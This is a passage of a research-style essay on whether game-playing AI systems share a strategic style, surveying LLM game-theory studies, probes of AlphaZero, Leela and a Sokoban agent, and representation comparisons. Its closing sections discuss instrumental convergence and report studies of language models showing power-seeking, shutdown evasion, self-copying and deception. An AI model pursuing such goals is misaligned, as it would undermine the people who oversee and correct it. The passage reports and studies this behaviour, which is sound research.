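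| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving of the three | Claude Sonnet 4 escalated steadily, often beyond its announcements |

The model most sensitive to time differed between the two papers. In 2025, Gemini responded strongly when a game was likely to end soon, while GPT hardly reacted. In 2026, GPT-5.2 reacted most. The median of its highest escalation in each game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one, while Claude's stayed around 850. Payne's 2026 summary also makes the parallel between the papers look closer than it was, because it calls the earlier Claude a flexible and sophisticated strategist, while the 2025 paper had stressed its forgiveness.

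Both the game and all three models had changed, so the comparison can't show whether a difference came from the game or from the newer models. The deadlines were also part of particular scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that their effect can't be fully isolated.

However, none of the three models ever chose any of the eight listed concessions, even when losing. Payne suggests that training may have made giving in harder to learn than escalating, or that the models may have treated every concession as ruinous to their reputation. A shared refusal to concede is the kind of tendency that c would capture, but no humans played the same game, so it is impossible to tell whether the models were unusually reluctant to concede or the rules made concessions unattractive to anyone.

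### Twenty-five models in 38 games

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) comes closest to a full experiment on style across both models and games. Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 standard games, including prisoner's dilemmas, auctions, bargaining and games of trust.

The models were alike in coordination and competition. The standard deviation of their coordination rates was only 6% of the mean (a coefficient of variation of 0.06). In the competitive games they came close to the strategies recommended in game theory, a similarity that competence explains better than style does. For example, in a sealed auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, they bid close to what the item was worth to them.

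Cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, so some models cooperated less than people and others more. The models also differed widely in the tenth and last round, when the other player can no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time and Gemini 3 Pro never did, while people usually cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time.

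Cooperation rates can change sharply between versions of a language model. Early signs of a shared cooperative style therefore can't be assumed to hold for newer versions, and neither can more recent figures. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), which reviews 15 comparisons with humans, includes a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 per cent of the time, against 37 per cent for people. In Affonso's results, the cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, while that of Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent.

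GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash played in both Affonso's study and the 2025 tournaments, and GPT-4o mini cooperated more in both. In Affonso's study, GPT-4o mini cooperated 50.3 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.5 per cent. In the tournament with the longest matches, the rates were 87.6 and 85.2 per cent. Affonso told the models exactly when the game would end, and used different opponents and versions of the game from the tournaments. A model's rank in cooperation may therefore be more stable across studies than how often it cooperates.

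Like an earlier version of Gemini, Gemini 3 Flash rarely forgave, cooperating only 0.3 per cent of the time after an opponent defected. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 4.5 per cent of the time, far less often than Claude 3 Haiku, although the two Claude models faced different opponents.

Models that cooperated often in the prisoner's dilemma did not demand less when bargaining, so even a(m), the consistency of a single model, is weak for a trait as broad as "niceness".

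Affonso's design has several weaknesses:

- Nine of the leading models played only against fixed strategies, while the other 16 also played one another. Claude's small Haiku models were in the larger group and its bigger models in the smaller one, so the 30-point gap in cooperation between them may partly reflect their opponents. GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Flash were in the same group, so this can't explain the gap between those two.
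- The nine leading models had one trial for each combination of game and opponent, and the other models had five.
- The trial counts for the two groups add up to about 58,000, but the stated total is 51,906.

Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, had ten smaller models play five single-round games against each other. They needed about 150 repeats of each match before the number of differences they could detect levelled off. Models in one family also differed sharply. In Chicken, where a player who dares wins unless the other does too, the 8-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite 4.1 dared 96 per cent of the time, while the 3-billion and 30-billion versions never did.

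### Poker, Werewolf and Diplomacy

Poker is closer to the games that started the debate. *Poker Arena* (2026) finds that leading models play it in different styles. Gemini put money in voluntarily before the first shared cards in 14.8 per cent of hands, and GPT did so in 32.0 per cent. Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, made 0.69 bets and raises for every call, while xAI's Grok made 3.34. A GPT model was again the most active in *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026), where GPT-5 mini entered 23.7 per cent of hands, the most of six models. GPT models may share a tendency to play more hands than others, but both results come from poker.

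*Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the share of hands a model enters as a measure of its intrinsic attitude to risk. Like Pluribus's folding, that share may partly reflect skill.

Kaggle Game Arena, a platform backed by Google, has much of the data that a study of style would need. In February 2026, Google DeepMind added poker and Werewolf to the platform's chess contests (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*). *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes 900,000 hands of poker between ten models. Two models played each series of deals twice, swapping seats the second time, so both received the same cards. In Werewolf, two of the eight players secretly try to eliminate the rest, and each model plays both honest and deceptive roles.

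But Game Arena ranks the models by strength, and in poker it prompts them to follow a theoretically optimal strategy unless they can exploit an opponent. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues explain that models might otherwise protect their money or play to entertain, which would hide how strong they are. Researchers studying style would want to observe those tendencies.

The chess results are also hard to use because any difference between Gemini 3 Pro's moves and Claude Opus 4.5's would mostly reflect skill rather than style. Gemini was rated 1,325 on the platform's own scale and Claude only 236, a gap that gives Gemini an expected score of 99.8 per cent.

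Diplomacy, a game in which players negotiate freely but can break their word, provides a better candidate for a shared tendency. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) reports that all the models broke promises of support or joint attack, 60 to 78 per cent of the time, more often than promises of defence or neutrality. The game itself may explain this, because players can often stay neutral without giving anything up. To show that it is an AI trait, researchers would also have to count how often human players break each kind of promise.

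Comparing models with people can show that an apparent trait of the models is one that people share. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two on all 144 basic types of game with two players and two choices each. Both the models and the people did worse as the games became harder to reason about, and the paper concludes that the decline is "not an LLM trait".

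### Prompts, human texts and assistant manners

A prompt can create a playing style in a few lines. *SAGE* (2026) creates poker opponents this way, telling one model to play as a reckless "Maniac" and another as an extremely cautious "Nit". Payne's nuclear crises also included roles, one of them a risk-tolerant leader. GPT-5.2 referred to this "leadership profile" when it assessed Gemini as erratic, so some of Gemini's reputation as a madman may have come from the role it was assigned.

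Details that should make no difference can also affect how models play. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) finds that rescaling the points changes how often models cooperate, even though the best strategy stays the same. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) finds that the language of the prompt had a stronger effect than the choice of model, and that unconditional defection was most common in Arabic. If all models receive the same English prompt, the prompt's effect can be mistaken for a common style.

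Some patterns do hold across models. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), four models started wars at very different rates but responded to changes in the game in the same direction. This shows that the models respond similarly to incentives, but competent humans might respond the same way.

Prompting models with personas can at least show that a test works. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) gives models personas with different concerns, such as equality or the environment, and estimates their preferences from their choices. Estimates from one game generally matched those from another about as well as they matched the instructions. So a disposition can carry over between games and researchers can detect it, at least when the disposition was prompted.

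It is harder to rule out that the models were recalling human strategy books. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memory was of little use in their tournaments because the endings were uncertain and the opponents unfamiliar. But general advice would still have helped, even though memorised moves would not. For example, Tit for Tat is famous for cooperating first and punishing defection, and a model that had absorbed this lesson could apply it to any opponent. Several models could then share a style because they had learned it from the same human texts.

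Training as an assistant could also make models unusually accommodating. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), players contribute to a common fund to avert a possible disaster. Most models paid roughly their fair share even when there was no risk of disaster and paying could not benefit them. This looks like an accommodating default that several models share. But assistant training can't explain how every model plays, since Payne's models never made a concession and GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated. Researchers could test the explanation by comparing each model with a copy from before its assistant training.

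### What a full experiment would need

A convincing experiment would include at least ten models from several developers, with more than one version of each. The games should be of different kinds and include some that no published strategy guide covers. The experiment would also need the safeguards proposed for chess and StarCraft, such as human players of similar strength. Here, those players should get the same instructions as the models.

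The test should also present each game in many wordings. It could follow *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses 40 alternative stories for each game without changing the choices or payoffs. Testing ten models on ten games, with 150 repeats per game spread across the wordings, would require 15,000 plays against one opponent. That is easy for a single-round game but would take a lot of computing for chess.

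Nobody appears to have run such an experiment. Affonso tested suitable models on suitable games but compared them only with published human averages, and registered tests of other wordings without running them at scale. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* includes human players of the same games, but every game is a single choice between two options. Game Arena could provide some of the missing evidence by adding human players and rerunning its poker matches without the instruction to play optimally.

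## Looking for shared structure inside the networks

Tests of behaviour can show that AlphaZero and AlphaStar act alike, but they can't establish the causal reading, which is a claim about why. Two networks might both restrict their opponents' options for unrelated reasons. One might have learned to count the opponent's good moves, while the other imitated strong players who happened to play that way. Two networks might also calculate mobility in the same way, but if one gave it great weight and the other almost none, watching them play wouldn't reveal the similarity.

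Researchers can look for shared structure by examining each network's *activations*, the numbers its units produce as it processes a position. No published study appears to have done this for AlphaZero and AlphaStar together, and most of the relevant work is on chess.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

A *probe* is a simple model trained to read a given concept from a network's activations. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues used probes to look for ideas that human players would recognise. They defined a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position, such as whether a player still has both bishops, or how mobile a player's pieces are compared with the opponent's. Many of their concepts came from the scoring formula of an older version of Stockfish, and they wrote another 116 themselves.

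Let z be the list of 16,384 activations in one layer of the network and c the value of the concept. The probe predicts c as w · z + b, where training chooses w and b to minimise

average of (w · z + b − c)² + λ × (Σ|wᵢ| + |b|)

The second term pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe has to rely on a few activations. That makes it harder for it to work out a complicated concept that the network itself never computed. For each concept with a continuous score, McGrath and colleagues trained a probe on 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on 30,000 others. They measured its accuracy by r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average.

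One control trained probes on the raw board instead of the activations. If a probe predicts mobility much better from the activations than from the board, the network has done part of the calculation. A second control replaced the concept with random numbers, to check that a probe could not predict arbitrary values from so many activations.

Many concepts became easier for probes to read starting at about step 32,000 of a million. By step 64,000, probes could predict Stockfish's overall score for a position with an r² above 0.75 from the tenth of the network's 20 layers onwards. McGrath and colleagues also used the concepts to predict AlphaZero's value estimate. Material was the first to become important to this prediction, at around 16,000 steps, followed by mobility, king safety and threats from about 32,000.

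Mobility already affected AlphaZero's evaluations at 32,000 training steps, long before it approached perfect play, so high skill alone may not explain the effect. AlphaZero was still weak at that stage, and the version from step 64,000 beat it in about 80 per cent of their games. This doesn't show that the effect is specific to self-play, because human beginners also learn early that active pieces are good.

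McGrath and colleagues treat the weight of each concept in the value estimate as a stand-in for AlphaZero's style. This is a looser meaning of style than a preference among about equally good moves, because a network that weighs mobility wrongly is simply weaker. Kramnik's comments on the early versions show how style and strength can be confused. He found that the 64,000-step version made long-term sacrifices whose danger the 32,000-step version underestimated. The 128,000-step version sometimes accepted such sacrifices, defended well and won with its extra material, which suggests that some of the 64,000-step version's boldness was bad judgement.

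The probes also provide some internal evidence about AlphaZero's sacrifices. After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's score for material imbalance became harder to predict from the later layers. McGrath and colleagues take this as a sign that AlphaZero values material differently from Stockfish, as its games had suggested. But the later layers might also hold the same information in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

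Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline in another chess network, a transformer that plays at grandmaster level, which suggests that such drops may be common. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, they could read concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the network's early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in deeper ones. If the layers closest to the choice of move are the hardest to describe in human terms, probes for human concepts may miss much of what determines style.

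#### Similar concepts, different openings

McGrath and colleagues repeated the probing on a second training run and found that the concepts developed in much the same way. The choice of moves was less consistent. In the Ruy Lopez, an opening in which White's bishop attacks a knight on move 3, they compared the replies that four separately trained AlphaZero networks preferred before searching:

| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
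|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

McGrath and colleagues see no major theoretical difference between the two replies, so preferring one over the other is almost purely a matter of style. The networks were trained with the same algorithm and differed only in their random seeds. Similar concepts in two networks therefore don't guarantee similar preferences, although the probes covered too few runs to show that networks with opposite preferences had the same concepts.

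#### What a probe cannot establish

A successful probe shows that activations and a concept vary together, but the network may be tracking something else that usually accompanies the concept. For example, a player who is winning tends to have more mobile pieces, so a mobility probe might partly measure who is winning. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and add that there is no r² threshold above which a network definitely represents a concept.

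A network may represent mobility without using it to choose moves. To find out, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the moves change. But the altered activations may be unlike any the network normally produces, in which case the result may be meaningless.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A probe finds only concepts that someone thought to look for. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) instead searched AlphaZero for ideas that people might not have. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), describes the method using pairs of lines from AlphaZero's search, one that AlphaZero preferred and one that it rated as worse.

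Let z⁺(t) be the network's activations t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻(t) those at the same point in the worse one. For a concept that the preferred line increases, Schut and colleagues look for a non-zero vector v, with the sum of its absolute entries as small as possible, such that

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

If AlphaZero chose a line because it led to more active pieces, v might represent piece activity. The inequality is reversed for concepts that the chosen line avoids, such as losing a piece.

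The researchers then kept only the vectors that passed two tests. First, examples of the concept had to help another AI that had not learned it improve faster at positions where it applies. Second, the concept had to contain information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. Amplifying concept vectors inside the network also changed its moves, which is evidence that the network uses them.

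Four leading grandmasters tried to find AlphaZero's moves in positions based on the surviving concepts, studied its solutions to some examples, and then tried new positions:

| Grandmaster | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but Schut and colleagues describe no comparison group that solved both sets of positions without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. Some of the gain could therefore have come from practice or from an easier second set. Schut and colleagues call the work a small-scale proof of concept.

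One of their examples hardly fits the word "relentless". White's queen and rooks were ready to attack the black king, and most players would have captured with a rook to continue the attack. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back to its own first row to regroup on the other side of the board, a slow plan that took pressure off the king. A single position cannot show how often AlphaZero prefers such plans, and the method is designed to select ideas that are rare in human games.

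Concepts of this kind are also hard to look for in StarCraft. Schut and colleagues found it difficult to name them without oversimplifying, and a concept without a clear description has no obvious counterpart in another game. The concept's vector doesn't help identify one, because its entries refer to particular units in AlphaZero's network.

### Learned planning in chess and Sokoban

AlphaStar played without tree search, but a network can learn to look ahead internally without a search program. If both systems had learned to do this, they could still have planning in common.

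#### Looking ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine based on AlphaZero's approach. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela's policy network with search switched off in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The network is a transformer that keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares.

The researchers ran Leela on a puzzle and again on a slightly altered board, for instance with one piece added. Using a technique called *activation patching*, they then copied the activations of a single square from the second run into the first and measured how much this reduced the probability of the correct move. They chose alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but had little effect on a weaker network, so that superficial patterns would be less likely to explain the results.

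The square where the player's piece would land on its *next* turn was unusually important. Patching it in the tenth layer reduced the log odds of the correct current move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The average effect was 0.55 for the most important of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the destination of the current move.

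Jenner and colleagues also found part of the route this information takes. An *attention head* is a component that passes information between squares. In one head, they set to zero the single number that controls the flow from the later move's destination to the current move's destination. The correct move's log odds then fell by over 1.5 in more than one puzzle in ten. Removing all 4,095 other connections in that head had a much smaller effect.

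A probe predicted where the player's next move would land with 92 per cent accuracy. The same kind of probe scored 15 per cent on a copy of the network with random weights.

The puzzles were not typical chess positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 and kept the about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. In 83 per cent of these, the opponent's reply was to the same square as the first move, usually because the first move was a sacrifice. The evidence for look-ahead was stronger in this group than in the other puzzles. Because each puzzle has only one winning move, finding a sacrifice shows Leela's skill and is not evidence that it shares AlphaZero's tendency to sacrifice pieces.

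*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that Leela's look-ahead varies greatly with the position and can extend seven moves ahead, and that the network considers several lines of play. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests of Jenner and colleagues on puzzles that a chess network "forgets", and argues that learned preferences override the look-ahead. If so, two networks could have the same look-ahead mechanism and still choose different moves because they learned different preferences.

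#### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned to solve Sokoban puzzles with four boxes on an 8 by 8 grid. The agent has no search program and no built-in model of what its actions will do. Its network runs three rounds of computation before each action.

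Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict two things about every square: the direction, if any, from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction, if any, in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each probe was given only the 32 activations for that square in one layer, yet did far better than a probe given the square itself.

The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The agent extended these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, working on several at once. In one example, it began with an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues could also steer the agent into forming and carrying out a plan of their choice by altering the activations that represented the plan.

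During training, these plans emerged at the same time as the agent's ability to do better when given extra time to compute. This suggests that the agent uses the extra time to improve its plan.

#### How similar are the two mechanisms?

Both networks represent future actions, and changing these representations changes what each network does now, so the similarity is not just in the terms used to describe them. Both also store information about a future move at the squares involved, but their designers probably made this likely by giving each square its own set of activations.

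The networks seem to plan differently. The Sokoban agent builds a route for the whole puzzle and can revise it over several rounds. Leela processes a position in one pass through 15 layers. Jenner and colleagues traced information about a later move back to the current one along a single line of play, but they don't claim to know the full algorithm. Leela also has to allow for an opponent, whereas nothing in Sokoban moves unless the agent moves it.

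Planning alone would not be a style, because cautious and aggressive players both plan. But internal look-ahead might explain a shared style if it made networks favour a certain kind of move, such as one that pays off late. Neither study tests this, and there appears to be no comparable study of AlphaStar.

### Comparing activations directly

Another approach is to compare all of two networks' activations at once, without choosing a concept first. A common measure is *linear centred kernel alignment*, or CKA. Researchers give both networks the same n inputs and record the activations in two tables, X and Y, with one row for each input and one column for each unit. After subtracting the average from every column, they calculate

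CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The result is 1 if the two sets of activations have the same shape, apart from rotation and overall size, and 0 if no unit in one network has a linear relationship with any unit in the other. The networks may have different numbers of units, but each row of X must come from the same input as the corresponding row of Y.

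Chess and StarCraft have no inputs in common, and choosing the pairs arbitrarily can produce almost any answer. Suppose each network has only one unit. The chess unit has the values −1, 0 and 1 in three positions, and the StarCraft unit has −2, 0 and 2 at three moments. Paired in that order, they give

CKA = 4² / (2 × 8) = 1

If the researcher swaps the first two StarCraft moments, the numerator becomes 2² and CKA falls to 0.25. Nothing about either network has changed.

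A researcher could pair situations with the same value estimate, such as a chess position and a StarCraft moment where each network estimates a 70 per cent chance of winning. But both networks learned to predict the result, so some similarity would follow from how the researcher chose the pairs. That similarity would show that both networks track who is winning, but it would be little evidence of a shared style.

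The chess variants that Tomašev and colleagues studied are much better suited to this method. Ordinary chess and No castling share most of their positions, so a researcher could give the same positions to the AlphaZero trained on each. Additional training runs on ordinary chess would show how much similarity to expect when the rules are the same.

#### Do capable networks converge?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues argue that networks become more alike as they improve, even when their training data and goals differ. They propose that these networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, because images and text are projections of the same underlying world. For example, the same dog can be the source of a photograph and the sentence "a dog is running", so good models of photographs and good models of sentences might both end up representing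 the dog.

Much of the evidence uses *mutual nearest neighbours*. For each input, researchers list the k other inputs that one network represents most similarly to it, do the same for the other network, and measure the overlap between the two lists. If k is 10 and four inputs appear in both lists, the score for that input is 0.4.

Critics have since questioned how much of this convergence depends on the measure. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that better performance is linked to greater similarity only under this nearest-neighbour measure, and that researchers disagree about what the networks are converging towards. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the similarity in near neighbours remains robust. This supports the narrower claim that capable networks match in which things they represent as alike, but not necessarily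 in how far apart they place everything.

Even the original hypothesis gives little reason to expect AlphaZero and AlphaStar to converge, because a chess position and a StarCraft battle are not two views of the same event. A defender of the common style could answer that both games are contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and that the networks share this abstract structure. The existing evidence comes mostly from images and text and does not test that idea. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) says that researchers have largely not explored whether networks converge in how they represent the effects of actions.

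### Moving a trained network to another game

If two games require similar internal structure, a network trained on one should have a head start in the other. Soemers and colleagues tested this in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (2021). They trained networks by self-play, much as DeepMind trained AlphaZero, and transferred them between board games and variants in Ludii, a system with a large library of games.

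The usual network design makes it difficult to transfer a trained network to another game, because the final layers have a separate output for every possible move in one game. Soemers and colleagues used *fully convolutional* networks, which apply the same small filters all over the board and so can handle boards of different sizes. They tested the networks in the new game before and after further training.

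The fair comparison for a transferred network is a new network that receives the same amount of training in the second game. If the transferred network does worse, its earlier training has hurt it. This could easily happen between games that look alike. Suppose a line of four stones wins in one game and loses in another. A network trained on the first game would detect these lines in the second but play to complete them, so shared internal structure can coexist with opposite goals.

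Successful transfer would show that some of what a network learned is useful in both games, but not that the network had kept its style. To test style, researchers could take two equally strong chess networks, one of which sacrifices pieces more often, and train both on a chess variant until they were equally strong there too. If that network still sacrificed more often, its tendency would have carried over to the new rules.

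Transfer cannot explain a resemblance between AlphaZero and AlphaStar themselves, because AlphaZero started from random weights and AlphaStar from human games of StarCraft.

### A paired intervention test

The work on AlphaZero, Leela and Sokoban suggests that the causal reading could feasibly be tested. Researchers could find the same feature in two networks trained on different games, alter it in both, and see whether the networks' choices shift in the same direction.

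Leela and the Go program KataGo would be a practical first pair, because both are open-source. A suitable feature is mobility denied, the share of the opponent's legal moves that are clearly bad, because researchers can define it in the same way for chess and Go. The test has four steps:

1. Collect positions from each game in which neither side has a clear lead, and calculate mobility denied as if the player to move had passed. In chess, leave out positions where that player is in check.
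2. Train a linear probe to predict this number from the activations in one of the network's middle layers. Let u be the direction of the probe's weights, scaled to length 1.
3. Replace the activations z with z + αsu, where s is the standard deviation of z · u across the positions. Setting α to 1 strengthens the concept by one standard deviation, and setting it to −1 weakens it by the same amount.
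4. Take new positions with two about equally good moves, one of which restricts the opponent more. Measure how much the probability of the restrictive move differs between α = 1 and α = −1.

Suppose strengthening the concept raises the average probability of the restrictive move from 50 per cent to 58 per cent in chess and 55 per cent in Go, while weakening it lowers the probability to 43 per cent in chess and 46 per cent in Go. The total effect is then 15 percentage points in chess and 9 in Go, in the same direction.

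That would be modest evidence on its own, because two effects with random signs agree half the time. If the researchers chose five independent concepts in advance, all five would agree by chance only once in 32 tests. They should also repeat the procedure with about a hundred random directions, to check that disturbing the network does not by itself cause a change of this size.

Another check is whether the altered networks still play well. If strengthening the concept makes Leela blunder, its new choices reflect damage to the network and are not evidence about style. Smaller values of α reduce this risk, and a real effect should grow steadily as α increases.

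The probe finds the network's representation of how restricted the opponent already is, not a preference for restricting the opponent further. Strengthening that representation might therefore lead the network to stop restricting the opponent and start the final attack. The method that Schut and colleagues used may work better because it compares lines that AlphaZero preferred with lines that it rejected. Researchers could apply it to pairs of lines that differ mainly in how much they limit the opponent's mobility, to look for a direction closer to a preference.

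Agreement between Leela and KataGo could still come from strong play in general, so the researchers would need to run the same test on networks trained to imitate strong human players of both games. If those networks responded in the same way, the shared mechanism would not be unique to systems that learn by self-play. If only the self-taught networks did, the next step would be to test a StarCraft agent. That would require access to the network itself, not just recordings of its games, and a reliable way to decide when two StarCraft actions are about equally good.

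## What a real similarity would imply

Suppose a well-controlled test found that AlphaZero and AlphaStar both prefer moves that restrict the opponent, even when other moves are about as good. The implications for other AI systems would depend on why the two share this preference.

### From cause to consequence

If the preference comes from high skill or from the reward for winning, any strong player should have it, human or machine. *Instrumental convergence*, an article on Arbital, a wiki about AI safety and mathematics, points out that two very powerful chess engines are more likely to solve a problem the same way than two weak ones, whose quirks can lead them to different solutions. Go openings are an example. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) argues that programs which learned without human games ended up with much the same families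 of openings that people had developed over centuries.

Restricting the opponent is also older than self-taught networks. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, relied on searching an enormous number of positions. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* describes how Deep Blue built up an advantage in the second game of that match and then denied Kasparov any counterplay. He was so surprised that he accused IBM of cheating. One game doesn't establish a tendency, but it shows that a program can play this way without AlphaZero's training. If skill alone explains this style, studying human champions would tell us as much about the next game-playing AI as studying AlphaZero would.

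If the systems play alike because they control the game faster and more accurately than people can, limiting them to human speed and accuracy would remove that advantage. The similarity would still matter wherever software competes with people in real time, but it would reveal little about how the software chooses between plans.

If the resemblance comes from the training method, changing the method should change the resemblance. Zahavy and colleagues produced ten different chess players from AlphaZero by modestly changing the reward, so engineers may be able to remove an unwanted tendency without losing strength. We would also have little reason to expect the same tendency in systems trained very differently, such as language models.

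If the similarity comes from structure that the networks learn internally, findings about a network trained on one game may help researchers understand a network trained on another. Someone who had worked out how Leela represents a restricted opponent would have a good hypothesis about what to look for in KataGo, though they would still have to locate it from scratch because the two networks have different units. They might also be able to find the tendency in a new system before it had played a match.

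### The argument from instrumental convergence

Some people would take the resemblance as support for a much broader idea called *instrumental convergence*, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. Thorstad quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, in which these intermediate goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Survival is the usual example. Turner and colleagues mention that in Atari games, avoiding virtual death helps an agent whether it is trying to complete the game or to satisfy its curiosity.

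The argument from games is strongest if AlphaZero and AlphaStar both learned to keep their own options open and limit their opponents', even when another move was just as good. Chess and StarCraft have different rules, and nobody rewarded either system for mobility, so two separate training processes would have produced the same intermediate goal. A habit that persists when it brings no benefit might also persist outside the game. This would be evidence from real trained systems, whereas the power-seeking theorem concerns ideal ones.

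Researchers have used the behaviour of game-playing agents as evidence for instrumental convergence. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites a finding that language models trained to maximise reward in a game took the most power-seeking actions. Harris and Suo reported in 2022 that agents became "emergently competitive" although nobody had programmed them to compete, and called this direct experimental evidence for the thesis.

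#### Zero-sum games

The main reply is that chess and StarCraft are *zero-sum*, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss. Restricting the opponent is then useful almost by definition. Let v(r) be a player's expected score after the opponent's reply r. A good opponent chooses the reply that is worst for the player, so the position is worth

min over r of v(r)

Removing some of the replies, with everything else unchanged, can raise this minimum but never lower it. If the possible replies leave the player with expected scores of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, the position is worth 0.4, and removing the third reply raises that to 0.6. The one exception in chess is removing the last legal move without giving check, because that is stalemate, a draw.

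This reasoning fails when the players share interests. Suppose a trader can offer a deal worth 5 to each side or walk away, which leaves each side with 1. An agent that prevented the trader from making the offer would lose 4, so agents with shared interests have good reason to protect each other's options.

*Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025) raises the related objection that Harris and Suo's work and similar experiments may create the conditions for the zero-sum competition in their results.

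A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much this weakens the argument. Suppose someone gives instrumental convergence a 50 per cent chance of being true of AI systems in general. They would expect strong players of zero-sum games to restrict their opponents with a probability of 95 per cent if the thesis is true and 90 per cent if it is false. Observing the behaviour should raise their confidence only to

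0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 51 per cent

Now suppose agents restrict others in a game where doing so gains them nothing, and the two probabilities are 60 and 20 per cent. The same calculation gives 75 per cent. The second experiment is therefore far more informative, even though the behaviour is less likely to appear.

Some games allow cooperation. OpenAI Five's five networks played as a team, and Diplomacy rewards alliances. Researchers could train agents by self-play in games with partly shared interests and count how often they limit another player's options without benefiting from it. If the agents did this often, the zero-sum objection would no longer apply.

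#### Winning as the only goal

AlphaZero and AlphaStar also have an unusually simple aim. Thorstad separates the claim that something would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He distinguishes both claims from a third, that agents will pursue power to a catastrophic degree.

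AlphaZero's reward depends only on the result of the game, so if restricting the opponent helps it win, nothing in the reward counts against doing so. This makes games the setting where an agent can most easily go from finding that an action is useful to taking it, and a poor guide to how agents with several goals behave.

An agent can sometimes keep its options open without taking options from others. Thorstad reports an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering people could reduce an AI's own options, because it would have fewer agents to interact with. A chess program doesn't lose options this way, because its opponent is only an obstacle.

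Finally, AlphaZero can choose only among legal chess moves, and none of them gives it more computing power or prevents someone from switching it off. Its chess games are therefore not evidence that it would do these things if it could, though it might.

#### A test outside games

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, looked for instrumental tendencies in the language model OLMo-3-7B-Think at 16 points in its training. They gave each version the same 76 tasks, which test for behaviour such as evading shutdown, making copies of itself and deceiving people. They used another language model to judge whether each response contained instrumental reasoning.

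| Stage of training | Responses with instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from preferences between answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

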